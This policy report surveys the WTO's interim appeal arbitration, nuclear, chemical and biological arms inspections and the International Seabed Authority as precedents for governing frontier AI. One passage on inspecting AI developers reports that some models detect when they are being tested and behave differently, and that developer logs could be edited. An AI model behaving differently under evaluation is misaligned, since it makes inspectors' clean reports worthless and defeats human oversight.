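Colombia and the EU agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body in a dispute about frozen fries. In 2018 Colombia imposed anti-dumping duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The EU complained in November 2019, a few weeks before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. In July 2020, the two sides agreed to send any appeal to arbitrators.

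They used the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA, which 47 members had notified to the WTO on 30 April 2020, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. It relies on an article of the WTO's dispute rules that lets the parties choose arbitration. Before the panel's report becomes final, the side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work and takes the case to three arbitrators, whose award binds both sides. Other WTO members are notified of the award but do not vote on it, so nobody can block it. The usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

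Colombia lost most of its case before the panel and appealed on 6 October 2022. The arbitrators issued their award 76 days later, within the 90-day limit that the Appellate Body had often missed, and upheld most of the panel's findings. Compliance took far longer, and the EU, dissatisfied with Colombia's first attempt, brought the matter back to the WTO. In late 2025 Colombia reported that it had removed the remaining faults. The EU thanked Colombia but noted that the case was still under surveillance.

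The arrangement has decided one other appeal, on the EU's complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing in other countries. In July 2025 the arbitrators reversed part of the panel's ruling and found China in breach. This case is stronger evidence for the MPIA than the fries case, because a major power accepted the arbitrators' jurisdiction on an important question of technology policy and lost.

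By September 2026 the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) had 62 participants, counting the EU and each of its member states, and covered 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. That figure presumably includes participants' trade with outsiders, which the arrangement does not protect. Participants include China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and Mexico, but not the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea or Türkiye. Britain joined in 2025 because it saw no immediate prospect of ending the impasse over the appeals body, according to a government strategy quoted in *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

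Pelc found in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that governments joined mainly for the chance to challenge their trade partners. If so, the arrangement becomes more attractive as more of those partners join. There have been only two appeals in six years, but Okonjo-Iweala argues that the better measure is participants' promise not to appeal into the void against one another. That promise may lead some governments to settle or accept a panel's ruling, and a count of awards would not include those cases.

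Brazil participates in the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), but the arrangement doesn't cover its dispute with the United States, which has not joined. If a panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. MPIA participants choose their pool of ten arbitrators by consensus, so any one of them could block new appointments, much as the United States has done at the WTO.

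### Dues and reform talks

In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 organizations, but the WTO was not among them. In March 2025, however, the United States was reported to have paused its contributions, which make up about 11% of the WTO's budget, while it reviewed its support for international organizations. It then owed its dues for 2024, and it is unclear how much it has paid since. Unpaid dues weaken the whole organization, not just the appeals process that is affected by blocking the appointment of judges.

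Members agreed in June 2022 to restore a fully working dispute system by 2024 but missed that deadline, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, ran the first round of talks until his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. The United States circulated a paper in 2023 that contained no proposals. The blog found no reported movement on dispute settlement after December 2024. Members' views converged only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and some differences remained there too.

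A ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform. In April the United States told members that they needed to consider whether a reformed system was possible at all before any engagement would be productive. But it has rejected the argument that the Appellate Body should operate fully in the meantime. The other members therefore cannot end the blockade by negotiating, because the United States doubts that talks would be useful.

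WTO members held information sessions on disputes in the autumn. The session on 27 October covered other ways to resolve a dispute and the possibility of making panel reports final. Disputes have a separate process from the wider reform talks, which, according to the official account, cover decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. In October, the WTO (2026) reported "a clear shift toward more substantive and focused discussions" in the wider talks, but Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) was much gloomier.

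### Consensus and its alternatives

The WTO's founders ended the losing party's power to block a ruling, but they let any member block the appointment of an appeals judge. In practice, blocking appointments allowed losing parties to block rulings again. The founders had avoided this problem for panels by letting the director-general choose the panelists when the parties could not agree. A similar default for appeals judges might have kept the Appellate Body functioning.

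Founders of a new tribunal could also keep judges in office until their successors arrive, or have them elected by majority vote. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges of the International Court of Justice, and no country has a veto in those elections. The founders could also allow no appeals. Van den Bossche, a former judge on the WTO's appeals body, lists the right to appeal as an unusual feature of the WTO system in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body* (2021). Without an appeals court, a losing country can't block a ruling by appealing to a body that has too few judges to hear the case, but a bad first ruling is also harder to correct.

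The argument for consensus is that powerful states may not join a tribunal if others can choose its judges over their objections. The United States also had few other ways to correct rulings it considered wrong, because three-quarters of the members would have had to adopt a different interpretation. Founders who want to remove the veto over judges might give members an easier way to overrule a decision for future cases. This would reduce the judges' independence, though probably less than letting one government close the court.

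Electing judges by majority vote would keep a tribunal in existence, but it would not make the United States obey it. The International Criminal Court's members elect its judges by a two-thirds majority, and the United States responded to the judges' rulings with sanctions. For frontier AI, a better appointment rule may at best let other countries keep using the tribunal among themselves after the United States turns against it.

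The MPIA shows that an appeals system without the United States can be worth having, but it began with advantages that an AI tribunal would lack. Its participants already had agreed trade rules, working panels and a procedure for retaliation. The United States had helped to build all of these and did not disable them. The participants also trade a great deal with one another, so they have plenty of disputes to litigate without the United States. In frontier AI, most of the important developers are American, so a tribunal without the United States would have far fewer cases that mattered.

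Trade restrictions are one way to pressure a country that refuses arbitration. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent appeals a ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and will not accept a substitute. Countries with large markets could similarly restrict AI products from a state that refused to answer a claim. But the EU can make this threat because other countries need its customers. If an American AI agent disabled a hospital in a small country, that country might have little leverage because it needed the agent's developer more than the reverse.

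## Arms inspectors: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

WTO panels can decide most trade disputes from published laws and customs figures. Arms inspectors have to enter factories, laboratories and storage sites, which is a lot more to ask of a government. The United States has agreed to such inspections at some nuclear and chemical sites but refused them for biological ones. It also helps pay for a network that detects nuclear explosions, although the Senate rejected the treaty that set it up.

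| Subject | What the United States accepted | What it exempted or refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear sites | Inspections that no treaty required of it | Anything of direct national security significance | Inspectors work at very few American sites |
| Chemical weapons | Destroying its stockpile and opening its chemical industry | Any inspection the president considers a security threat, and analysis of samples abroad | India passed similar limits, and the US stockpile was gone by 2023 |
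| Nuclear tests | Signing the ban and funding the monitoring | Ratification | The monitoring works, but nobody can send inspectors |
| Biological weapons | The ban of 1972 | A protocol to add inspections | The ban still has no inspectors |

### Nuclear safeguards at American sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which Norway's prime minister compared the proposed AI institution, runs a system of checks, called safeguards, meant to show that a country is not diverting nuclear material from power stations or research into weapons. The government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors compare the declarations with the operators' records, measure some of the material, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved it between visits.

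The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, called safeguards, but does not require them of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). The checks are meant to catch a country building its first bomb, and these five already have bombs that the treaty lets them keep.

In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would cost their nuclear companies money and expose trade secrets, while American competitors faced neither problem. The United States therefore offered to open its own civil nuclear sites to inspection. The agreement, known as the voluntary offer, took effect in December 1980. Its purpose was to show other countries that safeguards would not put them "at a commercial disadvantage" (quoted in Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues,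 2009, *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*).

The United States must accept safeguards at all its civil nuclear facilities except those of "direct national security significance", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol Bulletin* (2008), but it decides which facilities are eligible. The International Atomic Energy Agency chooses few of the eligible facilities, presumably because its inspectors have more to do in countries where a secret weapons programme could begin. When choosing, it considers, among other things, whether a visit would give useful experience with new methods or equipment.

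Uribe and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory reported that in 2009 the agency was applying safeguards at two American sites. One was a store of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The other was the K-Area at Savannah River in South Carolina, which held plutonium from the weapons programme. By their account, none of the country's roughly 100 power reactors was under safeguards. The United States therefore offered its commercial competitors only modest reassurance, since a German reactor operator had to admit inspectors and an American one almost never did.

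After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing its safeguards inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Governments that accept it must declare more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. They must also grant "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit more locations at short notice and take environmental samples to look for undeclared work.

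The United States signed its version of the Additional Protocol in 1998. The Senate consented in March 2004, on the condition that the president first certify that procedures were in place to protect sensitive information during inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*. The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009. Congress had described American participation as "completely voluntary" in the findings of the implementing law, *22 USC 8101*.

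The American version copies the whole model and adds a national security exclusion. This lets the United States refuse any access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them, without giving the agency or any other government a reason. The exclusion covers everything under the Defense Department's jurisdiction and can extend to contractors' factories. Where the United States does admit inspectors, it can use "managed access", for example by covering equipment or restricting their route through a building.

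This was still generous by the standards of the five nuclear-weapon states. Russia excluded any case that would endanger its "security or the national interest", which is wider than the American wording. Russia and China also deleted the articles on complementary access. Britain and France mostly report only work connected with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Uribe and colleagues argue that the more fully the nuclear powers submit to the system, the harder it is for anyone else to justify doing less.

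World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force* (2009) called the protocol "largely symbolic" in the American case. That is a fair description of what inspectors could learn, because a government that can refuse access to any site without explanation proves little by allowing access to others. But American officials still had to prepare civilian laboratories for foreign visitors and separate civilian work from defence work at each one, which may partly explain why ratification took so long.

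### The Senate's terms for chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member. It bans chemical weapons, requires members to destroy those they have, and gives inspectors access to private chemical plants as well as military sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, make routine visits to sites that governments have declared. Any member can also ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

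The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. The timing helped its supporters, because the convention needed ratification by any 65 countries and had reached that number the previous autumn without the United States. If the Senate had refused, the rules would still have applied to most of the world, American companies would have faced restrictions on trade in some chemicals, and the United States would have had no seat on the council. The American chemical industry had advised the negotiators and lobbied for ratification.

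The price was 28 conditions, "covering virtually every issue of interest and concern", as President Bill Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, put it. The convention's articles allow no reservations, so the senators wrote most of their demands as instructions binding on the president. The U.S. Senate (1997) set these terms, among others:

- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
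- If an inspector deliberately leaks an American company's secrets and the company loses money, the OPCW must waive the inspector's legal immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual dues until the president certifies that the company is satisfied.
- The United States pays no more than $25 million a year towards the OPCW's costs, adjusted for inflation, though Congress can approve more.
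- If the owner of a site refuses entry, American officials must get a warrant. A routine visit needs an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection needs a criminal one, based on probable cause.

The last condition protects a constitutional right against unreasonable searches, so any treaty that sent inspectors into American companies would probably need a similar one. It also complicates challenge inspections, which are meant to find evidence of a violation, because a criminal warrant requires some evidence already. A government that requested such an inspection based on secret intelligence might have to let an American judge see part of that intelligence.

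Congress went further in the 1998 law that put the convention into effect. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right of refusal. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably to reassure companies that a treaty inspection will not turn into a search for other offences. The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from financial, personnel and research data unless the convention requires access.

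Supporters of these limits wanted to protect military secrets and companies' proprietary information. Sending a chemical sample abroad could reveal how a company makes a valuable product, even if the product has nothing to do with weapons. Critics answered that other governments cannot have much confidence in results from the inspected country's own laboratories. They also warned that others would use the American limits as an excuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

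India soon adopted similar limits on inspections. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if the inspection would harm India's national security or "economic interests". This exemption covers fewer sites than the American one but allows more reasons for refusing. The act's chapter on *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture* also bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside India, in wording very close to that of the American law.

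Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological arms, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that India and Russia had noticed the American exemptions and begun taking steps to copy them. The similar wording and the dates make imitation the most likely explanation, though India might have wanted to keep its samples at home anyway. Tucker thought the right of refusal did the most damage, even if no president ever used it. A country such as Iran could claim the same right, and the United States would find it hard to object.

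No president is known to have used it. The United States weakened the inspections in other ways. It declared its chemical industry sites three years late, in May 2000, so European companies received most of the early industry inspections until their governments refused to accept any more. When inspectors reached American plants, US officials drew the site boundaries so narrowly that the inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. Tucker noted that the companies were generally more willing to compromise than their government was.

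The United States also accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons but did not ask for a challenge inspection there. Tucker offered two possible reasons: a request might have exposed American intelligence, or Iran might have answered by demanding an inspection in the United States. No member had asked for a challenge inspection by 2001, and none is known to have done so since.

In April 2002 the United States accused the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and led a vote to remove him, which passed by 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions. Bustani said Washington wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to inspections there while the United States was making its case for war. The tribunal that hears employment cases from international organizations ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. The head of an AI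 inspectorate would need better protection against dismissal than Bustani had.

The destruction of the American stockpile went much better, though slowly. The convention set a deadline of April 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, and the United States missed both. People living near the depots feared the smoke from incinerators, and the Senate had told the president to look into other methods. Koplow (2013) describes how Russia and other countries with stockpiles also fell behind. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition under the OPCW's supervision. The OPCW (2023) said it had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons worldwide.

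The exemptions did not prevent this success, partly because the United States wanted the same result as the inspectors. In 1985, before the convention existed, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile. The exemptions would matter if another government suspected a hidden American programme, and the system has never had to handle such a case.

### A test ban that is not in force

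The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, however small. Negotiators in Geneva needed consensus but could not reach it, mainly because India objected. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later.

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests, and that American scientists might need to test ageing warheads to be sure they still worked. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would be of limited military use, and that computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion could keep the warheads reliable. They also thought the treaty favoured the United States, which had already carried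 out more than 1,000 tests and so had the most data. Sixty-two senators had asked their leaders to postpone the vote, so the result probably reflected party politics as well as doubts about verification.

The nuclear test ban treaty would not have taken effect in 1999 even if the Senate had approved it. The treaty lists 44 countries that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, and all of them must ratify it before it takes effect. By August 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, most recently Tonga. It still lacks ratification from nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

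The list was meant to ensure that no nuclear power gave up tests while a rival could still conduct them. The aim is sensible, but the method gives each of 44 governments, including North Korea's, a veto. It also removes the pressure that worked on the Senate in 1997, when the chemical convention was about to take effect without the United States. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organization, has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together. That would address the nuclear powers' worry about rivals but still leave six other countries to persuade.

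In November 1996, signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna to start building the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The commission now runs a nearly complete network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. It has four types of station, which detect seismic waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

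Analysts can locate a seismic event by comparing when its waves reached several stations. They can usually also tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and produces a different mix of waves. Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical blast may look the same. Analysts can confirm that it was nuclear from certain forms of xenon, a gas that nuclear fission produces and that can leak from underground. The data centre in Vienna passes all of these data to the signatories, which decide for themselves whether someone has tested a bomb.

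The United States has historically paid more than a fifth of the commission's budget, and it hosts over 30 of the stations. It has its own detection system, but the international system includes stations in places where American instruments would be unwelcome, and other governments are more likely to trust evidence that does not come from the US government.

North Korea has provided the best test of the network, with six nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. The first, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton of TNT, small for a nuclear weapon, and the network was only about half built. More than 20 seismic stations detected it anyway, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up xenon that fitted a release from the test site. The network also detected the other five explosions, but gas was less dependable evidence. The stations found no xenon after the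 2009 test, and after the 2013 test it reached a station in Japan only after 55 days. Floyd says the network can detect even a relatively small explosion anywhere in the world, as reported in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

The record weakens the argument about hidden tests that senators made in 1999, but does not refute it. In October 2025 Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". His energy secretary said soon afterwards that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a small test in June 2020. The organization in Vienna said that its network had recorded two seismic events at the time, both far below the size at which it can reliably identify a nuclear test, and that it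 could not determine their cause from the data.

Inspectors on the ground might have settled that dispute. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council could send a team to search a suspicious area, but the council will not exist until the treaty takes effect. The United States could then pursue its accusation through the council, but it has refused to ratify the treaty. China has refused too, so American ratification alone would not put inspectors at the Chinese test site.

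The treaty has had some effect although it is not in force. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The big nuclear powers' testing moratoriums began earlier and have other causes, including the end of the Cold War, but the monitoring network makes it hard to break one unnoticed. There is no sign that the United States has carried out a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

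### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it created no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. In 1995, negotiators began work on a protocol to let members check on one another.

Their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some production plants. A new organization would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites with two weeks' notice. The host would have controlled what the teams saw. Members could also have asked for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

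On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify. A company can use the same fermenter to make a vaccine or grow anthrax, and can clean it before inspectors arrive. A militarily useful quantity of germs fits in a small building that a cheating government would never declare. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the total with the records, but bacteria multiply, so a tally of stocks proves little. A clean report might even do harm if it led other countries to trust a government that was cheating.

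Mahley also said the visits would put commercial secrets at risk. A drug company may have spent years improving a strain of microbe or a production process, and a trained visitor could learn something about either. American drug companies opposed random visits, whereas chemical companies had supported the 1997 convention. The administration also worried that inspectors might learn where American defences against biological attack were weak, and that countries under export controls might use the protocol to demand that the United States relax those controls.

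Supporters thought Mahley was asking too much of the protocol. They expected inspections to make cheating harder and give governments a way to pursue suspicions, not to prove that a country had no weapons. They also pointed out that the rules on managed access let hosts hide sensitive equipment. Some complained that the United States called the inspections both too weak to catch anyone and too intrusive to allow. These objections are compatible, because inspectors could miss a cheat working at an undeclared site and still see an honest company's real operations.

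The concern about biodefence looked more suspect after September 2001, when press reports revealed that American agencies had been doing secret work close to the limits of the convention. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ production plant from commercial parts. Officials said both projects were defensive. The second supports Mahley's point about detection, since it was meant to find out how easily someone could build such a plant unnoticed. But both also gave other governments a reason to want visits to American laboratories.

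The talks ended in August 2001 without a protocol. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed to end the negotiators' mandate, and the delegates suspended the meeting for a year. When they returned, they agreed only to hold annual discussions. The other members could have finished a protocol without the United States but did not try. They worked by consensus, and several, including some that had let the United States take the blame, had their own doubts about inspections.

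Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to discuss compliance and verification again. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". No such system is known to be in use. The speech suggests that Trump accepts some uses of AI to enforce international agreements, although he objects to international control of AI itself.

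### Inspecting AI developers and data centres

Commercial secrets are a greater worry with AI than with drugs or chemicals. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copied it would have almost the whole product, whereas a chemical sample reveals only part of a process. A rival government would want the weights as well as the training methods and code, which are also valuable.

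Inspectors could test a model on the developer's own machines and leave with the results without taking the weights, much as outside researchers read the records of the Hugging Face attack in OpenAI's offices. A requirement to keep evidence in the country, like the one in the 1998 American law, would matter less if inspectors could bring their own tests and run them on site. But the 1998 law also generally puts research data off limits, and a similar limit would ruin this arrangement because research data are most of what inspectors would come to see at an AI company.

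The politics of the objection have also changed. The drug industry fought random visits, but in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common standards, and Anthropic's also asked for better verification. If they meant it, an American president would find it harder to refuse inspectors on the companies' behalf. Google and Meta have been less forthcoming.

Mahley's doubts about detection apply only partly to AI. A developer cannot train a frontier model in a small, undeclared building, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make, and as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the data center being built, and chip sales leave records. AI is more like nuclear material than germs because inspectors could count the chips and compare the total with what the manufacturers had sold.

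Inspectors would find it harder to verify what happens inside the building. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a dangerous model in the afternoon, just as the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's logs, which the developer could edit, unless the chips kept records that it could not alter. They could also test the finished model, but researchers have found that some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean report could give false confidence here too. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run copies on far less hardware, in places that no inspector will visit.

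The test ban network can detect a nuclear explosion from other countries because the explosion sends waves through the ground that the state responsible cannot stop. A training run sends out no such signal, so this method will not work for AI. Outsiders can estimate a data centre's size from its power supply and cooling equipment, but they cannot tell what its chips are computing. Signatories of an AI treaty that had not yet taken effect could still copy the test ban commission in Vienna by paying for a shared centre to collect incident reports and test results. The centre would have only the information about American developers that the companies or the US government sent it.

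National security may be the hardest objection to answer. The IAEA's national security exclusion is workable because civil and military nuclear work mostly take place at different sites, though American officials still found it laborious to separate them. A frontier developer may sell the same model to hospitals and to the Pentagon. If a treaty used the American wording of 2009, which covers any "information associated with" activities of national security significance, the United States could withhold the model itself.

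A narrower exclusion could protect particular customers and uses. Inspectors might test the general model but not see the military's prompts, the data the military added or the systems it built on top. The treaty could also require a government that refused an inspection to say so publicly and to offer another way of answering the inspectors' question. Neither the 1998 law nor the American version of the Additional Protocol requires this. India's example suggests that other countries would claim whatever exemption the United States obtained, so American negotiators would do well to ask for one they could tolerate China having.

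## The International Seabed Authority and a rival US licence

Unlike arms inspectors, who check existing sites, the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, decides whether companies may start work on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States has never joined the treaty that created the Authority, and it is now processing applications to mine the same seabed under its own law.

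### The licensing body and its court

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, along with its minerals, the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any of it, and countries must share the benefits of mining fairly. States that join the convention automatically join the Authority, which has more than 170 members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

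A company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority. A commission of 41 experts reviews the application, and a Council of 36 governments decides. By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Many cover nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The Authority also reserves some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, its own future mining company.

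The terms for commercial mining under this system are still uncertain. Governments have been drafting the rules since 2014, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, and still disagree about royalties, liability and environmental limits.

Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Unlike the International Court of Justice, the chamber is open to companies, so a contractor and the Authority can sue each other over their contract. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts, which avoids the enforcement problem Mexico had in Texas. But the judges may not substitute their own discretion for the Authority's, and they have no jurisdiction over the United States or over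 a company that holds only an American licence.

### Why the United States stayed out

Ronald Reagan's administration accepted most of the convention but not its mining chapter. The 1982 text obliged companies to sell mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and capped seabed production to protect countries with mines on land. It did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Council, and it allowed a later conference to change the mining rules without American consent. The United States voted against the text in April 1982, and Reagan announced in July that he would not sign it.

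Other industrial countries had similar objections, so governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994. The new agreement dropped the forced technology sales and the production caps. It guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined, and let groups of importing, investing or exporting countries block Council decisions. Bill Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, and the United States took part in the Authority provisionally until 1998. The full Senate never voted on them, and in 2012, 34 senators declared that they were opposed, enough to block approval.

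The United States still treats much of the convention as binding customary law. In 1983 Reagan accepted its balance of interests on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation and overflight, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone like the convention's. His acceptance did not cover the mining chapter. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), writes more broadly that the United States observes the convention as an expression of customary law. However, American governments have never accepted that the Authority alone may license mining.

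### From a stopgap law to the applications of 2026

Congress had already passed an alternative, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress meant the law to be an interim measure until a treaty took effect for the United States. The law also taxed the minerals so that the country could share the revenue. *The Ore Without a Common Court* (Perera, 2026) recounts that the tax lapsed in 1990 but the permits remained available. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, and none led to commercial mining.

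In late March 2025 The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply under the 1980 law. In April Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed agencies to speed up seabed mining. Within days, TMC USA applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

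On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let qualified companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. It justified the change by citing better technology and the data companies had gathered over decades, in a Federal Register passage quoted in The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026). TMC USA filed a combined application the next day. The application area had grown to about 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

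NOAA found the application in "substantial compliance" in March, as Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) reported, and in full compliance by May. Compliance meant only that the company had supplied the required information. NOAA must next decide whether to certify the application, based partly on whether TMC USA has the money, equipment and expertise. It had expected to decide by the end of October, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), but moved the date to mid-December. An environmental review would follow.

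TMC hopes to have its permit by the end of March 2027. NOAA official Erik Noble was more cautious at an industry conference in Japan, where he promised the first commercial permit within 12 months, according to Van Dyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

A separate TMC application, to explore about 122,000 square kilometres, is further along. NOAA certified it in May, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The headline is misleading, because NOAA must still complete an environmental review before it can grant the licence. On 30 September conservation groups sued over a certification. They said that NOAA had not let the public see studies of the project's effects or evidence that the company qualified, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration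 Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

NOAA is not known to have granted or refused TMC USA a licence or permit. The Trump administration awarded exploration leases in November, but these are in US federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), so they do not compete with the Authority's contracts.

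Other companies have followed TMC. The news site Mongabay found that companies had sought or obtained American rights to an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the area the international system had designated for mining, in an analysis republished by The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Companies filed most of the applications within a year and a half. Some applications overlap with one another, or with areas the Authority has reserved or contracted to other companies.

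### The Authority investigates its own contractors

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded to TMC's announcement in March 2025 by warning that unilateral mining would violate international law. She could do nothing to TMC USA, which has no contract with the Authority. But two other TMC subsidiaries have contracts: Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Naoero sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors. Each has exclusive rights to explore about 75,000 square kilometres, and TMC USA's application covers parts of both areas.

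In July 2025 the Council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. According to the order in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), all 21 contractors reported no compliance problems, and in March 2026 the experts' commission singled out two contractors. The commission asked NORI whether it had helped anyone take seabed minerals outside the convention, acted inconsistently with its own exclusive rights, or shared exploration data with outsiders.

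NORI asked the commission to explain its procedure and the legal basis for the questions. The chair replied that she could not answer until the commission next met. In June NORI and its Tongan sister company sued the Authority in the chamber's first contentious cases.

The judges ruled on interim measures on 18 July. They rejected NORI's request to suspend the inquiry, but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give NORI enough information to answer the questions. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that, to keep within their powers, the judges would consider only whether the Authority had treated the company fairly, not how it used its discretion. TMC welcomed the protection of its subsidiaries' rights, and the Authority said it would continue its work.

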